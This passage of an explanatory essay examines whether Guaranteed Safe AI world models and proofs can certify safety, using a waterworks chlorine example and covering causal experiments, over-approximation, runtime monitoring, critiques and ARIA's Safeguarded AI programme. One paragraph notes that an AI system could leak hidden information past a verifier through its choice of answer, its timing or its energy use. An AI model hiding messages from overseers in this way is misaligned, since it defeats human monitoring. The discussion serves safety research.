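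Acharya, Bhadane and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Distinguishing Cause from Effect*, prove general results of this kind. They consider two correlated variables, each with $k$ possible values, where either one causes the other or a hidden variable causes both. The strength of the correlation is at least $\varepsilon$, measured by how far the joint probabilities are from those of independent variables. With no logged data, the number of experimental cases needed to find the right explanation is of the order of

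$$\max\left(\frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

With a large enough log, the number falls to the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, but it can't fall further. If $k$ is 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, these expressions come to about 4,000 and 25, ignoring constant factors. The log would need billions of cases to achieve the full reduction.

For continuous variables, Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions*, give an algorithm for the same problem that needs of the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^\tau$ logged cases and as many experimental ones, with a different measure $\varepsilon$ of the correlation. The exponent is

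$$\tau = \max\left(2,\ \frac{2\beta+d}{2\beta}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each variable and $\beta$ measures how smooth the probability densities are. With ten dimensions, $\tau$ is 2 if $\beta$ is 5 but 6 if $\beta$ is 1. Someone therefore has to make an assumption about smoothness before the experiment to know how large it must be. Neither paper's result covers the waterworks, where the dose affects illness and a hidden variable also influences both.

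Passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing it. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that predicts how a treatment's effect varies with a continuous measurement such as rainfall. Suppose a test is meant to confirm that the model's error stays within chosen limits at every level of rainfall. The paper proves that if the test approves bad models at most 5% of the time, it also approves good ones at most 5% of the time. This is because the error could spike in a range of rainfall so narrow that the experiment contains almost no days from it.

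Fawkes and colleagues assume that the error changes smoothly from one kind of case to the next, which lets them calculate intervals likely to contain the true effect. The waterworks can instead settle for estimating the average illness rate over all days, or over all rainy days, without any assumption about spikes. But the randomised days have to resemble the days that the certificate covers. As Karlsson and Krijthe point out, comparisons between trials and logs assume that effects carry over from one population to the other.

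### Experiments for a whole graph

Certifying one output requires randomising only that output. Learning the causal graph of a whole system, including where hidden causes act, takes many more experiments. According to *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023), $\log_2(N)+1$ experiments are enough for $N$ variables if there are no hidden common causes. If there may be hidden common causes, $N$ experiments are necessary and sufficient to find the links among the recorded variables. For 100 variables, that means 8 experiments in the first case and 100 in the second.

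Those are figures for the worst case. Kocaoglu and colleagues show that fewer experiments are enough when each variable has few direct links. They first find out which variables influence which others, directly or indirectly:

1. Number the variables in binary.
2. For each digit, run one experiment that randomises every variable with a 1 in that place, and another that randomises the rest.
3. In each experiment, record an influence wherever a variable that was left alone depends on a randomised one.
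4. Fill in indirect influences by following chains.

Any two variables have numbers that differ in at least one digit, so each is randomised in some experiment while the other is left alone. For 100 variables this takes 14 experiments. Further experiments find the direct links and the hidden causes. If no variable has more than $d$ direct links, the total number of experiments grows roughly as $d\log^2 n + d^2 \log n$ for $n$ variables.

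*Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2020) describes graphs for which any plan fixed in advance needs a number of experiments proportional to $n$. Feedback makes the task harder still. Even without hidden causes, a system in which ten variables all influence each other can require ten experiments, at least one of which sets nine variables at once. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) proves that hidden causes can increase both the number of experiments needed and the number of variables that must be set at once. Its method finds every link except a hidden common cause of two variables that directly influence each other.

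These counts assume that each experiment yields enough data to settle every question of independence. They also assume that the experimenter can set any variable, but a waterworks, for example, cannot randomise rainfall.

### Rare and catastrophic harms

Randomisation removes bias, but it doesn't make rare harms easier to measure. Suppose an output has caused no harm in $n$ independent trials. If the probability of harm is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

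$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 harmless trials, the probability of harm could still be 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials if none causes harm, and about 4.7 million if one does. A system with half that probability of harm would have only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without causing any.

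The waterworks would need more than 8,000 years to run three million trials at one dose a day. A popular chatbot might have that many conversations in a week, but they count as evidence only if they are as varied as the conversations the certificate is meant to cover.

The main obstacle to testing for catastrophic harms is that the trial itself could cause them, rather than the number of trials needed. If the true probability of catastrophe were one in a million per output, a trial of three million outputs would cause three catastrophes on average. Developers therefore must give any output they suspect could be catastrophic no chance of being selected. This deliberately violates positivity, so the log contains no evidence about what the output would do. Developers can randomise in a simulator instead, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator's model of the world.

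### Effects that appear only at full scale

Even a large, unbiased trial can give a wrong estimate of an output's effect in deployment. The equation for the coin toss gives the effect of an output on one case while the other cases continue as they did in the trial. This is enough to predict the effect in deployment if cases don't affect each other, an assumption known as no interference.

A navigation app can send drivers along a main road or down a side street. The main road takes 20 minutes however many cars use it, and the side street takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every hundred cars. In a trial, the app sends 100 of its 2,000 drivers, chosen at random, down the side street, and they arrive in 11 minutes instead of 20. If it then sends everybody that way, the journey takes 30 minutes. The trial correctly measured the benefit to a driver when few others take the side street.

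People who work with an AI system can cause a similar problem. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) discusses a trial in which a judge deciding on pre-trial detention saw an algorithm's risk score only in even-numbered cases. The judge might have ignored the scores to treat all defendants consistently, or applied patterns learned from the scores to the odd-numbered cases. Either reaction would shrink the measured difference between the two sets of cases, and neither could occur in the same way if the judge saw a score in every case.

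A person who receives an algorithm's advice on every decision may also come to rely on it too much, which is known as automation bias. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) shows that experiments can then give biased results if they randomise separately for each decision whether advice is given. It instead defines the effect as the difference between having had the algorithm for every decision so far and never having had it.

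To measure such effects, experimenters can randomise whole judges, or whole cities for a year at a time. At the waterworks, this would give households time to put away their water filters. But precision then depends more on the number of cities than on the number of days. If illness rates vary between cities with a standard deviation of one percentage point, detecting a half-point difference between two policies takes about 63 cities under each policy, even with perfect records of every day.

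## Can a safety world model be shown to omit nothing that matters?

Developers cannot run trials of outputs that might be catastrophic. A verifier that has to judge such outputs must rely on a world model, and every world model leaves things out. A sceptic can argue in four steps that no proof about such a model is an unconditional guarantee:

1. A proof about the model bounds real harm only if the model's probability of harm, for every output that the certificate permits, is at least as high as the true one.
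2. A model with variables left out meets this requirement if no omitted common cause links output and harm, if the model represents or bounds every route from output to harm, and if the relations it averages over stay the same under the certified policy.
3. Developers can rule out omitted common causes by design. But they need knowledge of the world to find every route, and they can test whether relations are stable only for changes that somebody has already tried.
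4. The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions that the verifier does not check.

The conclusion is right, but weaker assumptions are often enough, and developers can check some of them while the system is running.

### Errors on the safe side

The model only has to avoid understating harm. The chlorine model without rain was dangerous because it understated illness after a low dose. It also overstated illness after a high dose, but that error only led the verifier to reject a safe option.

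A certificate can also be right by luck. If a model put the risk of illness after a high dose at 2%, it would understate the risk, but the true rate would still be within the 4% limit. The certificate would be correct, though the proof would not be a good reason to believe it. A verifier can allow for some understatement by adding a margin. If the model never understates the probability of harm by more than one percentage point, it is enough to prove that the model's probability of harm is at most 3%. But justifying the margin requires knowing roughly how much the omitted variables could matter.

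*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), the paper that defined the approach, gives a formula for such a margin. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that meets the specification in the model for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For the formula to guarantee 99% over a year of daily doses, the model can be wrong on no more than about one day in a century. The formula suits occasional failures, such as a sensor that sticks, but it doesn't help with a missing common cause, because the model without rain is wrong about the low dose every day.

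Overstating every risk is not safe if the specification limits harm relative to doing nothing, because overstating the harm from doing nothing makes the system's outputs look better than they are.

### What the three conditions leave out

The conditions in the argument are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. An omitted common cause does no harm if the log contains a back-door set, such as the gauge reading, or if the model's probabilities come from a randomised trial.

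Whether a missing route matters depends on where the model's numbers came from. A model fitted to records of dose and illness includes the effect of every route that was active at the time, which is why leaving out tap chlorine was harmless. A model built from known mechanisms includes only the routes the modeller put in. Suppose high doses also corrode old lead pipes, and the lead adds 1.5 percentage points to the illness rate. A model based only on what chlorine does to germs would give 3.0% for the high dose, but the true rate would be 4.5%. If lead took ten years to build up in the water, a model fitted to only five years of records would leave out its effect too.

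The list must also require that the log contain examples of each output in every situation the certified policy will reach, and that the verifier allow for sampling error. With rain recorded, the operators' 10,000 days give an estimate of 3.0% for the high dose and a 95% upper limit of about 3.4%, which still passes.

### What developers can control

If software computes an output only from logged inputs and a random number, no hidden common cause can link the output to harm. But this guarantee covers only data the software itself produces. The world model for a new system usually has to come from older records of outputs that people chose for reasons nobody wrote down.

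The software must also be what its developers say it is. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that a proof about a design doesn't show that a given machine matches that design and has no back doors or manufacturing faults. Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system.

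Covering every route to harm is more difficult. One commenter on Dickson's essay says a programmer could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It would be far harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of ordinary requests, because the programmer would have to specify every way the program might affect other systems. The commenter expects biology to be much harder still, since people can at least reproduce software's behavior exactly.

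Developers can reduce the number of routes by restricting the outputs. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes DNA synthesis machines that make only sequences on an approved list. The proof then has to cover only the machine, and a biosafety board decides which sequences are safe. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI system's answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice could convey at most one bit of hidden information. A commenter adds that the time or energy the system uses to answer could convey more. Even with these restrictions, someone still has to judge whether the list of routes is complete.

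Whether relations stay the same depends largely on how people react. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe miles of autonomous driving might stop being good evidence if human drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them. They advise developers to assume that conditions will shift, since powerful AI is likely to create new situations. Past data can show only how people reacted to policies somebody has tried, and tests often miss even those reactions.

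### Assuming the worst about what is left out

The main answer of Dalrymple and colleagues is conservative over-approximation, which means building a model that allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more. Instead of a single probability for each outcome, the model can give a set of probability distributions, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. In the chlorine example, the verifier could allow for any weather:

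$$P(Y \mid do(a)) = \sum_u P(Y \mid a,u)\,P(u) \;\le\; \max_u P(Y \mid a,u).$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the bound holds however often it rains. The bound is 5% for the high dose and 10% for the low one. Both exceed the 4% limit, so the verifier cannot certify either dose.

Knowing roughly how often it rains is enough to fix this. If it rains on a share $r$ of days, the chance of illness after a high dose is $1\% + 4\% \times r$, which is within the limit as long as $r$ is at most 75%.

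| What the verifier assumes | Upper bound, high dose | Upper bound, low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Future days resemble those in a log of dose and illness | 52.1% | 51.8% |
| The risks in each kind of weather are known, but the weather could be anything | 5% | 10% |
| The risks are known, and it rains on at most 75% of days | 4% | 8% |
| The risks are known, and it rains on half of days | 3% | 6% |

Over-approximation can therefore replace an exact assumption about an omitted variable with a much weaker one. But to get beyond the first row, the modeller has to know that rain matters and how risky the water is in each kind of weather, because taking the worst case over a variable requires having thought of it.

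A loose bound can still be useful for comparing outputs. In either weather, the illness rate is at least one percentage point lower with the high dose than with the low dose. A verifier can therefore certify that the high dose is safer without data on how often it rains, as long as it compares the two doses in the same weather.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way, because an accurate model of human behaviour would probably be too complicated for anyone to understand. The world model would be nondeterministic, meaning that it would list possible behaviours for each person without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for all of them.

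At the waterworks, the set would include both the case where households keep their filters and the case where most give them up. Illness could then reach 5.5% with the high dose every day and 6.5% with the high dose only in rain. The low dose every day leads to 6.0% even if everyone keeps their filters. Nondeterminism protects the city from a wrong guess about its residents, but here the verifier would reject all three policies, including the high dose only in rain, which would in fact keep illness at 3.5%. The protection also depends on the set including what people really do. If some households switched to untreated well water and the set didn't include that case, illness could exceed these bounds.

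Ammann accepts limits of this kind. The approach suits problems that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as managing power grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out over large numbers.

### Models checked against physics

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if developers succeeded in building it. The last column of the table below adds what would justify leaving variables out of each kind.

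| Level | World model | Grounds for leaving things out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so any assumptions are hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | It predicts the data well |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models | It gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' judgement |
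| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof, given the laws and the starting conditions |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | None needed |

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on learned world models, many of which belong at level 1, and concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to establish safety. A model can contain everything its task requires but lack something needed for safety, because two situations with the same expected reward may require different precautions. For example, a robot's compressed picture of a room might lose an obstacle that is hidden from view, so the robot would predict a clear path and take it. The risk is greatest in models such as DeepMind's MuZero, which learn only what they need to plan for a reward. Models that generate video keep more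 detail, but a realistic picture can hide mistakes about cause and effect.

A sound abstraction comes closest to a proof that a model omits nothing that matters. Suppose a detailed model of the waterworks tracks the exact rainfall, and a simpler one tracks only whether each day is wet or dry. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if it allows a corresponding move for every move between states that the detailed model allows. Any accident that is impossible in the simpler model is then impossible in the detailed one. If the moves have probabilities, the simpler model must account for those too.

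This shows only that the simpler model leaves out nothing that matters in the detailed model. The detailed model needs the same kind of proof, which is why level 4 goes down to physics. Omohundro argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Another commenter on Dickson's essay replies that nobody could use that theory to predict how water freezes under pressure without having seen it freeze. Engineers choose different approximations for each problem and overbuild to suppress effects they can't model. A third commenter answers that physicists usually know what an approximation leaves out and can check it with a more exact calculation.

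Even if Omohundro is right, a safety world model needs more than the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that physical laws alone do not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on what human cells are like. Similarly, no physical law determines how many households filter their water. Modellers have to learn such facts from data, so they still face the problems of omitted variables.

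Abstractions can work well without a proof. DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulator that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat. According to Ammann, the simulator was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, although nobody had certified how large the simulator's errors could be.

Level 5 avoids the problem, but only for some specifications. A verifier could prove that the dosing software never requests more than the legal maximum, whatever the weather and whatever people do. It could not prove a limit on illness in this way, because in some possible worlds a high dose makes everybody ill.

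### The case against the programme

Dickson's strongest point is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and to the physical world only through models that roughly approximate it. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or that no transistor in its computer would fail. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Similarly, carmakers do not sell self-driving cars with a proof that they won't crash.

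The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports the criticism, because a system qualifies if the verifier's result for its policy and world model is acceptable. Only the paper's informal definition requires the model to cover all relevant effects.

Dickson and Ammann disagree most clearly about DNA. Dickson argues that to prove a virus is harmless, scientists would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that only an exact prediction would require simulating the whole body. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it needs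 a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biologists know far too little for proofs about biological harm, since about 40% of human RNA is still unidentified.

Ammann's method answers the demand for detail well, but it doesn't deal with routes to harm that the model leaves out. It covers viruses that enter cells through surface proteins. Dickson mentions that somebody could instead use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells. A virus could also harm people by destroying their crops. The method might prove that a virus cannot enter human cells, but not that its DNA cannot hurt anyone.

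One reader objected that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one in the paper, which also lists narrower goals, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is fair, and narrower specifications make the problem easier because fewer routes lead to the specified harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more generally, that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. But an accurate model inside an AI system is of little use to a verifier unless people can extract and audit it. An AI system can also do harm by accident, without understanding the world, as the one that chose the low chlorine dose did.

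Their other defence is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least has them written down, so outsiders can examine and dispute them. That is an advantage, but some approaches depend on fewer assumptions about omitted variables. A randomised trial includes the effect of rain even if nobody has thought of it, while a model includes rain only if somebody puts it in or fits the model to suitable data. Trials are unsuitable for catastrophic harm, though, so the two methods are better used together.

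### Monitoring the assumptions

The runtime monitor that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend can detect a problem much sooner if it checks the model's assumptions instead of counting harms. Suppose the certificate for the high dose assumes rain on at most 75% of days, but the climate changes and it rains on 90%. The rate of illness then rises to 4.6%. If each day is independent of the last and the monitor uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, counting rainy days gives it an 80% chance of detecting the problem within about six weeks. Counting days with illness would take about 19 years to give the same chance.

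A critic who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape called it "risible" to claim that researchers can build over-approximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful. The critic also wrote that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That objection is fair if "guarantee" means certainty. If the guarantee is conditional, it makes sense to check the conditions, though a monitor can check only those that somebody has written down.

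The computer scientist Tom Dietterich makes a broader objection: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved", because the proof would need a perfect measure of what the modeller does not know. Ammann responds by proposing to prove less. In one design, a verifier checks only that the AI system stays in states from which a simpler backup controller could return it to safety, so the verifier has to look only a step or two ahead.

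This works best when danger builds up visibly, as when a car drifts out of its lane. It would help less at the waterworks, where a low dose can make people ill the same day. The backup also needs a world model, though one with weaker assumptions. If households had already given up their filters, returning to the old operators' dosing would not restore the old illness rate. Ammann's design makes the proof easier, but it doesn't remove Dietterich's objection, because verification still requires knowing which states are recoverable.

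### The research in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which has moved towards problems where the environment is easier to describe. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency dropped the programme's machine-learning project because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple suggested a first demonstration, a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

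Ammann has since taken over as programme director. In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, makes cybersecurity the first priority, and moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI systems take over proving things, so the programme is also funding ways to help people find hidden assumptions.

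For scientific models with uncertain causal structure, such as those in epidemiology, the thesis suggests that it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. This is a significant concession, because the chlorine model is consistent even though it leaves out rain. Work on verifying correctness continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams that are developing languages for soundly over-approximating a wide range of systems. Some of these projects have finished, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

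ARIA's current call for proposals, described in *Funding opportunities*, is narrower. It offers £20 million for security software, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams. The teams must prove key security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do, so it serves much the same purpose as a world model.

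There is good evidence that such proofs are useful. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into other formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which proofs about software usually leave out. In ARIA's programme, a separate red team will attack each verified system. The team may find routes that the threat model missed, but only through attacks it thinks to try.
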